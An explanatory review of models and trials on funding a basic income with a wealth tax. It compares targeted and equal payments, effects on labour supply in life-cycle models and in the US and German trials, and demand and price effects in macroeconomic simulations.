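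The wealth distribution can become almost flat, with about as many agents at one level of wealth as at another. It can also have two peaks, interpreted as economic classes, although the peaks are not far apart. With strong redistribution and a high exemption, the most common level of wealth can be above the average, with a minority of poorer agents. This shape comes closest to a society with a large middle class. Agents gather near the exemption because the tax reduces the wealth of anyone far above it. The power-law tax produces the same shapes with smoother edges, but a second peak appears only at very high values of α.

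The exemption has little effect at the bottom of the distribution, where the size of the payment determines how many agents are very poor.

A society with a middle class and one without can have the same Gini coefficient. If wealth is spread evenly between zero and twice the average, the coefficient is 0.33. It is also 0.33 if half the households each own a third of the average and the other half each own five thirds of it. A government that wants a middle class would therefore have to look at the whole distribution.

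### Paying more to people who have less

In the five-household example, suppose the government keeps the flat 2% tax but divides the 20 it raises among the three households with wealth below 100, so each receives 6.67. The Gini coefficient falls to 0.674, compared with 0.682 under equal payments. To reach 0.674 with equal payments, the government would need a flat tax of about 3.1%.

Barros and colleagues worked out the long-run effect in their model of random growth without trading. They kept the flat tax at 1% and weighted each agent's payment by its wealth y, measured as a multiple of the average. In one version the weight declines smoothly:

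φ(y) = 1 + b / (1 + y/y_c)

The poorest agents have a weight of 1 + b and the richest a weight close to 1, and y_c sets how quickly the weight falls. In the other version, everyone below a cutoff y_c has a weight of 1 + b and everyone above it has a weight of 1. If b is very large, only agents below the cutoff receive anything. Barros and colleagues compare this case to Bolsa Família, the Brazilian programme that pays low-income families that meet health and schooling conditions.

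Equal payments give a long-run Gini coefficient of 0.36. The best smooth weighting lowers it to about 0.28, and a sharp cutoff at 0.692 times average wealth lowers it to 0.18. Equal payments would need a 4% tax to reach 0.18, so in this model ideal targeting reduces inequality as much as quadrupling the tax.

The best cutoff is also the most fragile, because it lies exactly at the point where the theory breaks down. In the long run, a steady state exists only if the cutoff is above

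α / (1 + α) = 2.25 / 3.25 = 0.692

where α is now the ratio of tax to luck in the model by Barros and colleagues. Close to this point the payment works like a guaranteed minimum: whoever drops below the line is quickly lifted back, and almost nobody is below it at any given moment. (Barros and colleagues write that a substantial fraction of the population benefits at this cutoff. By their own formula, the fraction below the line shrinks to zero there, so the statement can only be true of people who benefit at some time.) With a lower cutoff, ever fewer recipients share the money, and part of all wealth ends up with a vanishingly small group.

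The problem is milder in simulations that run in discrete steps, but at some cutoffs targeted payments still left more inequality than equal payments did. With 10,000 agents, a 1% tax raises 100 times the average wealth. If only 50 agents are below the cutoff, each receives twice the average wealth and jumps from the bottom of the distribution to near the top. The smooth weighting avoids such jumps and did better than equal payments at every setting that Barros and colleagues tested.

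Targeting payments reduces the total number of very rich agents, but it doesn't change how quickly the number of agents declines at successively higher levels of wealth, which depends on the tax rate and luck. An exemption with a fixed payment does affect this decline, because it requires a higher tax rate on the largest fortunes.

Narrow targeting also works poorly in yard-sale models with a flat wealth tax. In *Inequality, a scourge of the XXI century*, paying only the poorest 1% hardly changed the Gini coefficient, and payments had to reach at least the poorest 10% to have a real effect. Dias and Gonçalves (2023), in *Effectiveness of wealth-based vs exchange-based tax systems in reducing inequality*, found that the best share of the population to pay depended on the tax rate. With a tax of 11% per step, paying about the poorest quarter brought the coefficient below 0.25. With a tax of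 16%, it could fall to 0.14, but only if more than half of the population received payments. The agents make very large bets, so these rates are not comparable to annual taxes.

### What equal payments avoid

The simulated government has exact data on everyone's wealth and pays every eligible agent at once. A real government would need a means test, and it would sometimes pay the wrong people. Some people who qualify would not apply because of the paperwork or the stigma. If the poorest of the three eligible households in the example doesn't claim and the other two receive 10 each, the Gini coefficient is 0.678. This is still lower than with equal payments, but the poorest household is left with no wealth.

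In *The biased interaction game* (2026), fifty agents interact repeatedly and form three bands, each made up of agents with similar wealth. A flat wealth tax funds payments either to everyone or only to the lowest band. Targeted payments reduced inequality with less tax than universal ones. But with targeting, even a 1% tax blurred the boundary between the lowest and middle bands, which made eligibility unclear, and much of the cost fell on the middle band. With equal payments to everyone, the bands moved closer together but stayed distinct at moderate tax rates. The paper also predicts that targeting would make assessment slow and bureaucratic. This is plausible, but the model doesn't include administration, so it can't confirm the prediction.

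Combining an exemption with an equal payment may be a reasonable compromise, because the government would have to value only the property of people near or above the exemption. If the payment depended on wealth, the government would have to assess the possessions of the poor as well.

### A basic income in a model of incomes

*A Mathematical Model of Universal Basic Income and Its Numerical Simulations* (Bertotti, 2021) models incomes instead of wealth. It divides the population into 15 income classes, each covering a range 30% wider than the one below. People pay one another small sums, which gradually moves them between classes. Recipients pay tax on these sums, and the government distributes the revenue to everyone except the richest class. Equations track the share of the population in each class until the shares stop changing.

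Bertotti represents a basic income by leaving the lowest class, or the lowest two, empty from the start. People in the lowest occupied class never have to pay anyone, so nobody can fall further. With an average income of 16, this guarantees everyone an income of at least 1.0 or 2.3, which is 6% or 14% of the average. The Gini coefficients of income are:

| Tax system | No basic income | Lowest class empty | Lowest two empty |
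|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 20% for everyone | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 20% rising to 45% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 20% rising to 45%, with more benefits for the poor | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The income floor reduces inequality most where there is no tax, and less where taxes and benefits already reduce it. In a richer society with an average income of 24, the effect is smaller in every row.

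This is a weak test of basic income because nobody receives a separate payment and no tax funds one. Total income is the same in all three columns, so in a society without very poor people, others must have less income, and the model leaves this difference unexplained. Bertotti acknowledges that the cost of a basic income and its effect on work would need separate study.

### A basic income in a model of survival

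Sugarscape is a simulation from the 1990s in which agents move around a grid, collecting sugar and spice to stay alive. In *A Little Bit Goes a Long Way*, Milkowski, Gupta and Kremer-Herman (2025) gave every agent an equal amount of both at each step. Agents need between 1 and 4 units of each per step. They can also trade, lend, fight, have children and infect one another. Each run began with 250 agents and lasted 5,000 steps, or about 50 generations, unless all the agents died first. The researchers tested five payment levels and a version without payments, running each from the same 200 random starting points.

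| Sugar and spice paid per step | Societies that died out | Societies that grew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 131 |
| 1 of each | 2 | 197 |
| 2 of each | 10 | 188 |
| 3 of each | 56 | 139 |
| 4 of each | 78 | 113 |
| 10 of each | 83 | 109 |

The smallest payment did best. It covered the full needs of only the most frugal agents, so most still had to gather and trade. Larger payments did harm mainly by spreading disease, because illness raises an agent's needs and a generous payment keeps very sick agents alive long enough to infect many others. When the payment was 10 units of each resource, about 75% of agents had at least one disease.

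These results concern survival, and they depend on the model's rules for disease. A society where sick people can see a doctor would not necessarily have the same problem. The model also creates the sugar and spice for the payments from nothing, without taxing anyone, so the study can't show what happens when a wealth tax funds a basic income. Milkowski and colleagues report that the two smallest payments, which did best on survival, went with higher wealth inequality.

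### Whether the rate schedule or the amount matters more

Comparisons of tax schedules are often misleading because revenue changes too. Bertotti and Modanese (2014), in *Microscopic Models for Welfare Measures Addressing a Reduction of Economic Inequality*, used an earlier version of the income model. Widening the gap between the top and bottom tax rates by about 15 percentage points lowered the Gini coefficient by only 0.01, but it also reduced the government's revenue, so the result doesn't show the effect of the schedule alone. They found that cutting benefits for the rich was more efficient.

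Higher rates can also do little to reduce inequality if few people reach them. In Banzhaf's simulations, progressive taxes on gains left more inequality than flat ones, probably because the gains from individual trades were too similar for the higher rates to have much effect.

Giordano, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Economic Inequality*, separated the amount of tax collected from the tax schedule and found that the schedule matters a lot. At each step, the government in their model collects a set share of average wealth, using a power-law tax to divide the total among agents. A newcomer with a random amount of wealth, equal on average to the revenue, then replaces the poorest agent. With a progressive tax, the agents became almost equal even when the government collected little, and beyond a certain point collecting more made them slightly less equal. With a regressive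 tax, a few agents ended up with much of the wealth unless the total tax was large. An economy that had already become unequal also needed a larger tax to become equal again than an equal one needed to stay equal.

This model has no trading and no luck in investment, so once a progressive tax has levelled the large fortunes, only the draw for the newcomer can create new ones. Even a small tax is therefore enough. The amount matters more in models where luck keeps creating new fortunes. Barros and Martins (2025), in *Effects of taxes, redistribution actions and fiscal evasion on wealth inequality*, found that favouring poorer agents and paying out a larger share of the revenue both reduced inequality.

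In one round of the five-household example, doubling the flat tax and the payment reduces inequality far more than adding an exemption and keeping revenue constant. An exemption has more effect over many rounds, but the models by Lima and colleagues suggest that it reliably reduces inequality only when the government raises the tax rate enough to keep the payment from falling.

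## What unconditional payments do to the supply of labour

The exchange models can't show how redistribution affects work. Real households might work less when they receive a basic income, or more if it replaces a benefit that shrinks as their earnings rise.

### The choice between work and free time

Economists treat working hours as a choice between free time and the goods that wages buy. A worker with an hourly wage w, a tax rate t on wages and an unconditional payment b can spend

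c = (1 − t)wh + b

by working h hours. The worker adds hours until another hour of free time is worth more than the (1 − t)w it would earn.

A payment makes workers richer, and richer people usually want more free time. This is the income effect. A tax on wages lowers the reward for an extra hour of work, so workers give up fewer goods when they take an hour off. The substitution effect is their response to that lower reward, leaving aside any change in how rich they are.

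Suppose a worker earns 20 an hour for 40 hours a week, and the government introduces a payment of 100 a week.

| Policy | Income from 40 hours | Income from 41 hours | Reward for the extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 800 | 820 | 20 |
| Payment funded by taxing other people's wealth | 900 | 920 | 20 |
| Payment funded by a 12.5% tax on wages | 800 | 817.50 | 17.50 |

The wage tax takes 100 from the worker and the payment gives it back, so the worker is no richer but has less reason to work a 41st hour. Under the wealth tax, the worker is 100 richer and keeps the full 20 earned in that hour, as long as they spend it or own too little to pay the tax. If they saved it, a flat 2% wealth tax with no exemption would take 18% of it over ten years.

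How far hours fall depends on how people value free time. Suppose the worker has 50 hours a week to divide between work and free time, and chooses h to make

0.8 ln c + 0.2 ln(50 − h)

as large as possible. Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of goods or free time is worth less than the one before. The best choice is

h = 40 − 0.2b / ((1 − t)w)

If all the recipients are workers like this one, the hours they choose are:

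| Weekly payment | Hours, wealth tax | Hours, wage tax | Wage tax needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.0 | 38.9 | 12.9% |
| 200 | 38.0 | 37.3 | 26.8% |
| 300 | 37.0 | 34.7 | 43.2% |

If a wealth tax funds the payment, a payment of 100 reduces work by an hour, entirely through an income effect. If a wage tax funds it, the reduction is slightly larger and comes entirely from a substitution effect, because the worker gets back exactly what the tax takes. People therefore work less even when the payment is funded from wealth. The advantage of a wealth tax over a wage tax is small for small payments but grows quickly for larger ones, because workers who cut their hours pay less wage tax, and the rate has to rise again to make up for it. No wage tax could fund a payment above about 380 a week. If the payment also went to people without jobs, the wage tax would have to be higher.

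Replacing a means-tested benefit with an unconditional payment can strengthen the incentive to work. Suppose a benefit pays 300 a week to someone with no earnings and shrinks by 0.50 for each unit earned. A person who works 10 hours earns 200, receives 200 in benefit and gains only 10 from an eleventh hour. An unconditional payment of 200 would leave this person's income at 400 and double the reward for an extra hour to 20. But someone with no earnings would drop from 300 to 200. This loss of income would also push people to work, but it would hurt those who can't find a job.

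Many people can't make small changes to their hours and can only decide whether to have a job. Commuting and childcare make very short hours pointless, so a modest change in taxes or benefits can move someone between no work and a full week. In models of whole economies, much of the change in labour supply comes from these people.

### A basic income in models of the US economy

Life-cycle models calculate such choices for a whole population. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs* (Luduvice, 2024) replaces the main US means-tested benefits, such as food stamps and the tax credit for low earners, with an equal payment to every household. A tax on consumption balances the budget. The paper tests a payment of $120 a month per household, which keeps total spending the same as under the old benefits, and one of $1,000 a month, which Andrew Yang proposed in the 2020 presidential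 campaign.

Two studies share the main title *Universal Basic Income*. Daruich and Fernández (2022) model a payment to every adult of $1,000 a month in 2020 prices, on top of existing benefits and funded by higher taxes on labour income. Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten and colleagues (2022) add unemployment. People decide whether to join the labour force, and those who join may not find a job. The payment is 10% of GDP per person, or roughly $500 a month, and is also funded by a tax on labour income. The table compares each economy before the reform with the same economy after it has fully adjusted.

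| Reform | Tax that adjusts | Work | Capital | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luduvice, $120 per household | Consumption | Employment rate from 78% to 90% | +15% | +14% |
| Luduvice, $1,000 per household | Consumption | Employment rate from 78% to 73% | −5% | −8% |
| Daruich and Fernández, $1,000 per adult | Labour income | Hours −17% for college graduates, −23% for others | −27% | −20% |
| Jaimovich and colleagues, about $500 per person | Labour income | Participation −14% | −28% | −18% |
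| Jaimovich and colleagues, same payment from outside funds | None | Participation falls about a third as much | −10% | −6% |

In the $120 reform, employment rises by 12 points because benefits no longer shrink as people earn and many poor households receive less than before, not because people are given more money. This result is fragile, since most of the gain depends on the fixed costs of having a job. When Luduvice removed these costs and recalibrated the model, the same reform raised output by only 2% and left newborn households slightly worse off on average. When Luduvice kept the old benefits and abolished only their limits on savings, employment fell to 67% because more people could qualify without working. In an earlier version of the paper, Luduvice (2021) called the effect of the $120 reform on labour supply moderate.

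The $1,000 reform raises the consumption tax from 4.3% to 23.6%, so an hour's wages buy about 16% less. Labour input falls by almost 15% at first and ends up 9% lower. Most of the people who leave work have low productivity, so the Gini coefficient for pre-tax earnings rises from 0.66 to 0.70, but the Gini for disposable income falls from 0.50 to 0.47.

When Jaimovich and colleagues ran their model with the basic income funded from outside the economy, so that no tax had to rise, GDP fell by 5.6% instead of 18%. Taxes on labour thus account for about two thirds of the decline. The second-largest cause is that people with a guaranteed income save less for bad times, which leaves each worker with 7% less capital and lowers wages. The income effect is the smallest cause.

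None of these studies includes a wealth tax. The run with outside money is the closest substitute for studying the decision to work, because nobody pays tax on an extra hour, but it leaves out the effect of a wealth tax on saving. Luduvice came closer to capturing that effect by taxing income from investments. In this model, with a payment of $240 a month, labour input rose by 9% when the investment tax funded the payment and by 7% when a labour tax did. Capital stayed roughly constant under the investment tax but grew by 6% under the labour tax, and output was about the same in both cases.

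Daruich and Fernández studied effects that take generations to appear in full. Parents in their model spend money on their children's skills, but higher taxes on labour make those skills less valuable, so parents spend 6% less on the first generation born under the policy and 11.5% less in the long run. Fewer children go to college. The average marginal tax rate rises by 29 percentage points immediately. Because later generations earn less, it rises by another 6 points over time, and the cost of the payment grows from 18% to 28% of a shrinking GDP.

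In the model, an extra $1,000 a year in cash, with taxes unchanged, also improves the skills of children whose parents are out of work, but has almost no effect in families with incomes above $50,000. Under the full policy, more children without money from their parents go to college, but the higher tax outweighs these gains.

### Why the models disagree

Output rises only when the payment is small and replaces benefits that discourage work. Jaimovich and colleagues also found that when a basic income replaced part of the support for people outside the labour force, participation and output rose until the payment exceeded the support it replaced, and then fell. A large payment reduced work in all three models. The reductions differ in size partly because some payments were more generous than others, since $1,000 for each adult costs much more than $1,000 for each household.

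The models disagree more about whether people end up better off. Economists measure this by the change in consumption that would be as good or bad for someone as the reform. In Luduvice's model, the $1,000 payment is worth 3.9% of consumption to someone about to be born, because people have more free time and protection against bad luck, even though the economy shrinks. Households with children lose, since the payment ignores family size. In Daruich and Fernández's model, someone about to be born would give up 22% of consumption to avoid the policy. Adults alive when it begins lose 6% on average, although the least skilled quarter gain 1.7%.

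Parents' ability to invest in their children explains part of this difference. When Daruich and Fernández made children's skills independent of the policy, the long-run loss halved. Making job loss as common as studies of automation suggest also reduced the losses, but they remained large.

Daruich and Fernández found average gains for every generation when a consumption tax rather than a labour tax funded the basic income, but they attribute these gains to the change of tax, not to the basic income. People pay a consumption tax when they spend their existing savings, so part of it falls on wealth they already have. Taxing that wealth doesn't discourage the work that produced it. A wealth tax has the same advantage when the government first introduces it, but savers can respond to it afterwards.

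In the model by Jaimovich and colleagues, GDP for any given payment was higher under a more progressive labour tax than under a flatter one. Everyone who enters the labour force in the model starts in a low-paid job, so more people join when taxes on low wages are lower. This result concerns taxes on earnings, so we can't apply it directly to the rates of a wealth tax.

### Trials with real payments

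Trials pay people without taxing them to cover the cost. Participants gain as much from an extra hour of work as before, apart from any change in their other benefits, so a trial mainly measures the income effect. A basic income funded by a wealth tax would put people with little wealth in a similar position.

The largest recent US trial is the OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study, in Texas and Illinois. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports its effects on work. Two non-profit organisations enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 whose household income was at most three times the federal poverty level. A random 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000, the control group, received $50 a month. Average household income before the trial was about $29,900, so the larger payment added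 about 40%.

Researchers interviewed the participants halfway through and again a few months before the payments ended, with response rates of 97% and 96%. They also used employers' reports of earnings and time diaries from a phone app. Compared with the control group, people who received $1,000 a month

- were 3.9 percentage points less likely to participate in the labour market,
- worked one to two hours less a week,
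- and earned about $1,800 less a year, not counting the payments.

The reductions in hours and income were about 5–6% of the control group's average. Recipients' partners reduced their hours by a similar amount. For each dollar received, the recipient's other income fell by about 16 cents and the household's by about 29 cents. These effects grew during the trial.

Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and Vivalt and colleagues found no increase in childcare. Recipients' periods without work were 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months, but the researchers found no improvement in job quality and could rule out even small improvements. This is evidence against the hope that recipients would use the security to find better jobs, at least within three years. Younger recipients may have pursued more education, but the evidence is weak.

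The results differed by age. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports no statistically significant effect on employment or hours among recipients over 30, while those under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job. The researchers describe these comparisons as exploratory.

Recipients spent most of the money on consumption, especially services and goods that people use up quickly. Their spending on durable goods, education and training also rose, but by smaller amounts. On balance they saved little of the money, so a similar payment to people like them would add much less to their wealth than it did in the five-household example.

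The German trial produced a different result for work. It involved almost 1,700 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and had net incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month, according to Frankfurt School, a business school whose researchers took part. Of these, 122 received €1,200 a month from June 2021 to May 2024. Private donations paid for the trial, and the organisers arranged it so that recipients would not lose other benefits, according to an interview in *Debunking the Social Hammock Myth*, published by UBIE, a campaign group for basic income.

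In *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (2025), Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues report that recipients didn't withdraw from the labour market or significantly reduce their hours. They continued to work about 40 hours a week on average, according to the broadcaster DW.

The German trial had only 122 recipients, so a small reduction in hours could have gone unnoticed. If weekly hours have a standard deviation of 10 across people, a simple comparison of the two groups has a margin of error of nearly two hours in either direction. Adjusting for the hours people worked before the trial would narrow it. The German result rules out a mass withdrawal from work, but it doesn't clearly contradict the reduction of one to two hours in the US trial. The participants also differed, as the German trial focused on people with jobs, while only about 58% of the Americans were employed at the start.

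More than a year after the German payments ended, about 80% of the gains in well-being and freedom to make decisions remained, according to WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026). In the US trial, well-being had improved only in the first year. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists publish the designs of their experiments, has a July 2026 plan for analysing what happened after the US payments stopped. If the reduction in work persists without the money, the income effect can't be the whole explanation. Recipients might, for example, have lost experience that employers value.

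### From a trial to a permanent payment for everyone

In theory, a temporary payment affects labour supply less than a permanent one, because people spread the money over the rest of their lives. Daruich and Fernández gave people in their model an extra $1,000 a year and kept taxes and prices constant. Labour supply responded four and a half times as strongly when the payment lasted for life as when it lasted four years.

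In reality, the difference may be smaller for poor people. Recipients in the US trial used nearly all the money as it arrived, by spending more or earning less. Vivalt and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit the standard model, in which people plan far ahead. But even someone who spends each payment at once may hesitate to leave a career for an income that stops after three years.

A trial also leaves out the effects that appear only when a whole country takes part. If many people worked less, employers might have to raise wages. Governments would have to collect the money, and if they taxed wages, the substitution effect would discourage work. Parents might make different decisions about education. A wealth tax would make the people who pay it poorer, and the income effect would encourage them to work more, though many may be retired.

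Large reductions in labour supply in the models are therefore compatible with small ones in the trials. Daruich and Fernández checked their model against studies of lottery winners and other unearned income, and the income effects were similarly modest in both. Jaimovich and colleagues checked theirs against Alaska's annual oil dividend to residents. Participation fell by about half a percentage point in the model and, judging from the data, by less than one point in Alaska.

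Alaska's dividend comes closer than any trial to a permanent payment for everyone, and it required no tax on wages. Luduvice cites a study by Jones and Marinescu that found no effect on the share of Alaskans in work. But the dividend was only about $1,600 in 2019, so it is weak evidence of what a payment large enough to live on would do.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on taxes and other indirect effects. If every household reduced its earnings by 29 cents per dollar received, as households in the US trial did, a payment worth 18% of GDP would reduce earnings by about 5% of GDP. In Daruich and Fernández's model, a payment of that size reduces GDP by 20%. The trial covered low-income adults under 40, and richer or older people may respond differently. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a wealth tax would reduce work much less than a labour tax that raised the same amount,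 provided that it didn't reduce capital too much.

### An agent-based economy with motivated workers

Agent-based models can include effects of other people's incomes that life-cycle models usually leave out. *Multilayered Emergent Phenomena Caused by Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Takashima and Yagi, 2023) simulates 500 households, 60 firms, an equipment maker, a bank and a government for 360 months. All money circulates among them, apart from new credit from the bank. Firms set prices and output according to sales, and borrow to buy equipment when demand stays above their capacity.

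Each household's motivation to work falls as its income rises relative to the average. Motivation determines how much the household contributes to production and how much it earns. In one version of the model, motivation declines gently, and a household with an average income is about 5% less motivated than one with no income. In the other, motivation falls by half by the time income reaches one and a half times the average.

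The government taxes household income at 20% and company profits at 40%. Without a basic income, it spends the revenue on goods and on subsidies to firms. With a basic income, it first pays every household 20% or 40% of average income, then spends what is left on goods and subsidies. The basic income therefore replaces other public spending and requires no new tax.

| Version with a gentle decline in motivation | No payment | 20% of average income | 40% of average income |
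|---|---|---|---|
| Average work motivation | 95.9% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| GDP, in money | 4.02 million | 4.46 million | 4.42 million |
| Goods produced | 4,143 | 4,056 | 3,990 |
| Average price | 904 | 1,023 | 1,036 |
| Investment | 14.6 million | 14.1 million | 13.1 million |

Takashima and Yagi describe a fall in motivation of about 5% and compare it with the 5–10% reductions in earlier field studies. But average motivation is already 95.9% without a payment, and the smaller payment lowers it by only 0.2 percentage points. Even in the version with a steep decline, the larger payment lowers it by 1.4 points, from 95.2% to 93.9%.

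The model's assumptions make a large fall in labour supply unlikely. Motivation to work depends on relative income, and a payment to everyone brings incomes closer together, so poorer households lose some motivation and richer ones gain some. The model leaves out the usual income effect, in which people want more free time because they have more money. It also has no substitution effect from a higher tax, because tax rates stay the same. The study is therefore not evidence that a basic income has little effect on work.

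It is more informative about firms. With the smaller payment, GDP rises by 11%, but only because prices rise by 13%; output falls by 2%. Investment falls because a basic income spreads demand more evenly among firms, so fewer of them gain enough extra demand to need new equipment. The goods reach more people, with a larger share of households buying 6 to 10 items a month and a smaller share buying only 2 to 5. In the steep version, a payment of 20% of average income slightly increases production and investment, so the direction of these effects depends on how motivation responds.

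### Trained workers and a trained planner

Takashima and Yagi wrote the rule for motivation by hand. With reinforcement learning, agents can instead learn how much work is worth doing. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues built the AI Economist, a framework in which both the workers and the government learn by reinforcement. Sielmann added a basic income to this framework in *Simulating the Effect of Universal Basic Income on Social Welfare*.

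A few agents move around a grid of 25 by 25 squares, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. Every activity costs labour. An agent with z coins tries to maximise

(z^0.77 − 1)/0.77 − labour

This formula contains an income effect, because the more coins an agent has, the less it will work for another. An agent with 20 coins would do up to about 0.50 units of labour for one more coin, and an agent with 80 would do up to about 0.37. An income tax adds a substitution effect, because the agent keeps fewer coins for the same work. More skilled agents earn more coins for each house.

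A planner sets the income tax for seven brackets and learns to maximise equality multiplied by total coins:

(1 − G × N/(N − 1)) × total coins

where G is the Gini coefficient of coins and N is the number of agents. The factor N/(N − 1) corrects for the coefficient's lower maximum in a small group. The planner and the agents learn at the same time, so the agents adapt to new taxes while the planner adapts to their work. The planner ended up with tax rates close to those from a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, but slightly lower on low incomes.

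In Sielmann's version, the planner also chooses a basic income of up to 3 coins per tax period, and borrows if tax revenue doesn't cover it. Agents pay a regular licence fee, representing living costs such as food and rent. With the fee fixed at 2 coins, both equality and total coins were higher with the planner's basic income than without it. Sielmann attributes this to the payment letting every agent cover its expenses and take part in trade.

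This is weak evidence about labour supply. The framework already returns tax revenue to the agents in equal shares, so the basic income gives them extra money only when it exceeds the revenue. Episodes were also a tenth as long as in the original framework, and the agents built little. Most importantly, the agents had trained with a basic income, and Sielmann removed it without retraining them, so they may have produced less because the conditions were unfamiliar. Sielmann gives a similar warning about comparing the extended game with the original one. A fairer test would train a separate group of agents under each policy and measure how much labour they supply as well as how many coins they earn.

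## What the combined policy does to consumption, demand and prices

A basic income changes how much people spend as well as how much they work. Recipients in the US trial spent most of the money. If a whole country received such payments, firms would face more demand and could produce more, charge more, or both. The tax that funds the payments reduces other people's spending, so the overall effect depends on who pays and who receives.

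### Why a transfer from rich to poor raises spending

Poorer households usually spend a larger share of any extra income than richer ones do. If the government takes 100 from a household that spends 30% of any extra income and gives it to one that spends 90%, the two households' combined spending rises by 60.

| | Income | Spending | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer household | −100 | −30 | −70 |
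| Poorer household | +100 | +90 | +10 |
| Both together | 0 | +60 | −60 |

Total income is the same, but the two households together spend 60 more and save 60 less.

The extra 60 becomes income for the people who sell the goods, and they spend part of it. If each recipient spends 70%, the first sellers add 42, the next add 29.4, and total spending comes to 60 / (1 − 0.7) = 200. Some of the money goes to taxes and imports at each step. If only 35% of income returns as spending on domestic goods, the total is 60 / (1 − 0.35), or about 92.

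A wealth tax may reduce rich people's spending less than an income tax would. Someone who owns 5,000 and owes 100 might pay out of savings and cut spending by only 5, so total spending rises by 85 instead of 60. But people who expect to pay the tax every year may cut their spending by more.

### When demand raises output and when it raises prices

If firms have idle machines and can hire unemployed people, they can meet extra demand by producing more. Demand-led models assume that the economy usually has such spare capacity. In capacity-limited models, the available workers and equipment determine how much firms produce, so extra spending can't raise output. The difference matters because of an accounting identity:

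output = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

If output is fixed and consumption rises by 60, something else must fall by 60, or imports must rise. If there is no foreign trade and government purchases stay the same, investment falls by 60, which equals the fall in saving in the table. With less saving to borrow from, interest rates rise and firms cancel projects. In later years they have less equipment, so output falls too.

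Prices rise during this adjustment unless the central bank raises interest rates early enough to prevent it. Some prices may rise more than others. In *The Macroeconomic Effects of a UBI*, a review of nine modelling studies, Chrisp (2023) mentions that higher incomes for all poor households might simply lead to higher rents. In one version of Takashima and Yagi's agent-based economy, a basic income raised prices but not output.

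### A demand-led model of the United States

*Modeling the Macroeconomic Effects of a Universal Basic Income* (Nikiforos, Steinbaum and Zezza, 2017) was published by the Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank. It simulates three monthly payments: $250 for each child under 16, $500 for each adult, and $1,000 for each adult. The study uses a stock-flow consistent model from the Levy Economics Institute, with equations for consumption, investment and trade based on past US data. The government phases in the payment over four years from 2017, and the simulation runs until 2024.

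The model treats all households as one. If taxes on households fund the payment, that one household gets back what it pays, and GDP doesn't change. To include redistribution, Nikiforos and colleagues added a separate calculation in which the share of each extra dollar that people spend varies by income group, from 90 cents for the poorest fifth to 30 cents for the richest 1%. They chose these values in light of earlier research because the US spending survey only shows what share of their total income people spend.

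Chrisp lists the results with redistribution included. They compare the economy after eight years with a forecast that has no payment.

| Monthly payment | Yearly cost, share of GDP | GDP, funded by debt | Prices, funded by debt | GDP, funded by taxes | Prices, funded by taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 per child | 1.1% | +0.8% | +0.3% | +0.3% | +0.1% |
| $500 per adult | about 8% | +6.8% | +2.0% | +1.7% | +0.4% |
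| $1,000 per adult | about 16% | +13.1% | +3.8% | +2.6% | +0.6% |

The tax-funded gains come entirely from the assumption that households spend different shares of extra income. If every household spent the same share, the gain would be close to zero, as it is in the version with a single household.

Larger tax-funded payments also raise GDP less for each dollar paid out. The gain is about 25 cents per dollar for the child payment and 17 cents for the $1,000 payment, probably because the rich alone can't fund the larger plan. It needs revenue equal to about 120% of all the tax US households paid in 2013, so the average tax rate rises by 35 percentage points for the top 1% and by 11 points for the middle fifth. Many of the people who pay therefore have a fairly high propensity to consume. A wealth tax concentrated on the largest fortunes would avoid this problem if it could raise enough money,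 but Nikiforos and colleagues modelled only higher taxes on income.

They write that wages rise faster than prices in every scenario. In Chrisp's figures, this is true with debt funding. With tax funding, however, wages only keep pace with prices, so workers gain from more jobs rather than higher real pay.

The results depend on three stated assumptions: people don't work less when they receive the payment, higher taxes don't change anyone's behaviour, and the economy has plenty of spare capacity. As evidence of spare capacity, Nikiforos and colleagues point out that GDP in 2016 was 14% below the official forecast made ten years earlier. But an economy can fall short of an old forecast because firms never built the factories or trained the workers, in which case there is no idle capacity to use. The debt-funded $1,000 payment raises GDP by 13%, so nearly all of the 14% would have to be usable.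 The study also assumes that the US central bank doesn't raise interest rates in response.

### A demand-led model of the United Kingdom

*Macroeconomic implications of a basic income* (Kőműves, Thoung and Zagdanski, 2022) uses E3ME, a model maintained by the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics. The model divides the economy into industries, and each industry's response to demand is estimated from data on past behaviour. In the main scenario, the UK government pays £2,609 a year to each child, £4,174 to each adult under 65 and £9,392 to each older person. The gross cost is £321 billion, of which ending some existing benefits covers £154 billion. Higher taxes and social security contributions on earnings cover the rest.

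Unlike the Levy study, the study by Kőműves and colleagues assumes that people work less. It reduces working hours by 2% and the share of people in the labour force by 1% at the start. By 2035, incomes have risen by more than 20% in the poorest tenth of households and fallen by 7% in the richest tenth. Consumption adds 0.6% to GDP, but net exports subtract 0.2% because people buy more imports, leaving GDP 0.4% higher.

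Employment rises by 2.3%, almost entirely because people work shorter hours. If each person works 2% fewer hours and firms produce 0.4% more, firms need about 2.4% more people. It is unclear where these workers would come from. If 4 of every 100 people in the labour force were unemployed at first, close to the UK rate in 2022, a 2.3% rise in employment and a 1% fall in the labour force would leave fewer than one unemployed. That is implausibly low, unless higher wages drew people back into the labour force.

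Prices barely change, even though such low unemployment would normally put strong upward pressure on wages. This is because E3ME doesn't assume that the economy runs at full capacity, so firms meet extra demand by using their equipment more and later by investing. In another scenario, the central bank creates £81 billion a year of new money to pay everyone £1,224. GDP rises by 2.5%, and prices again barely change. Neither result shows that a basic income wouldn't cause inflation, because the model is built in a way that lets extra demand cause little of it.

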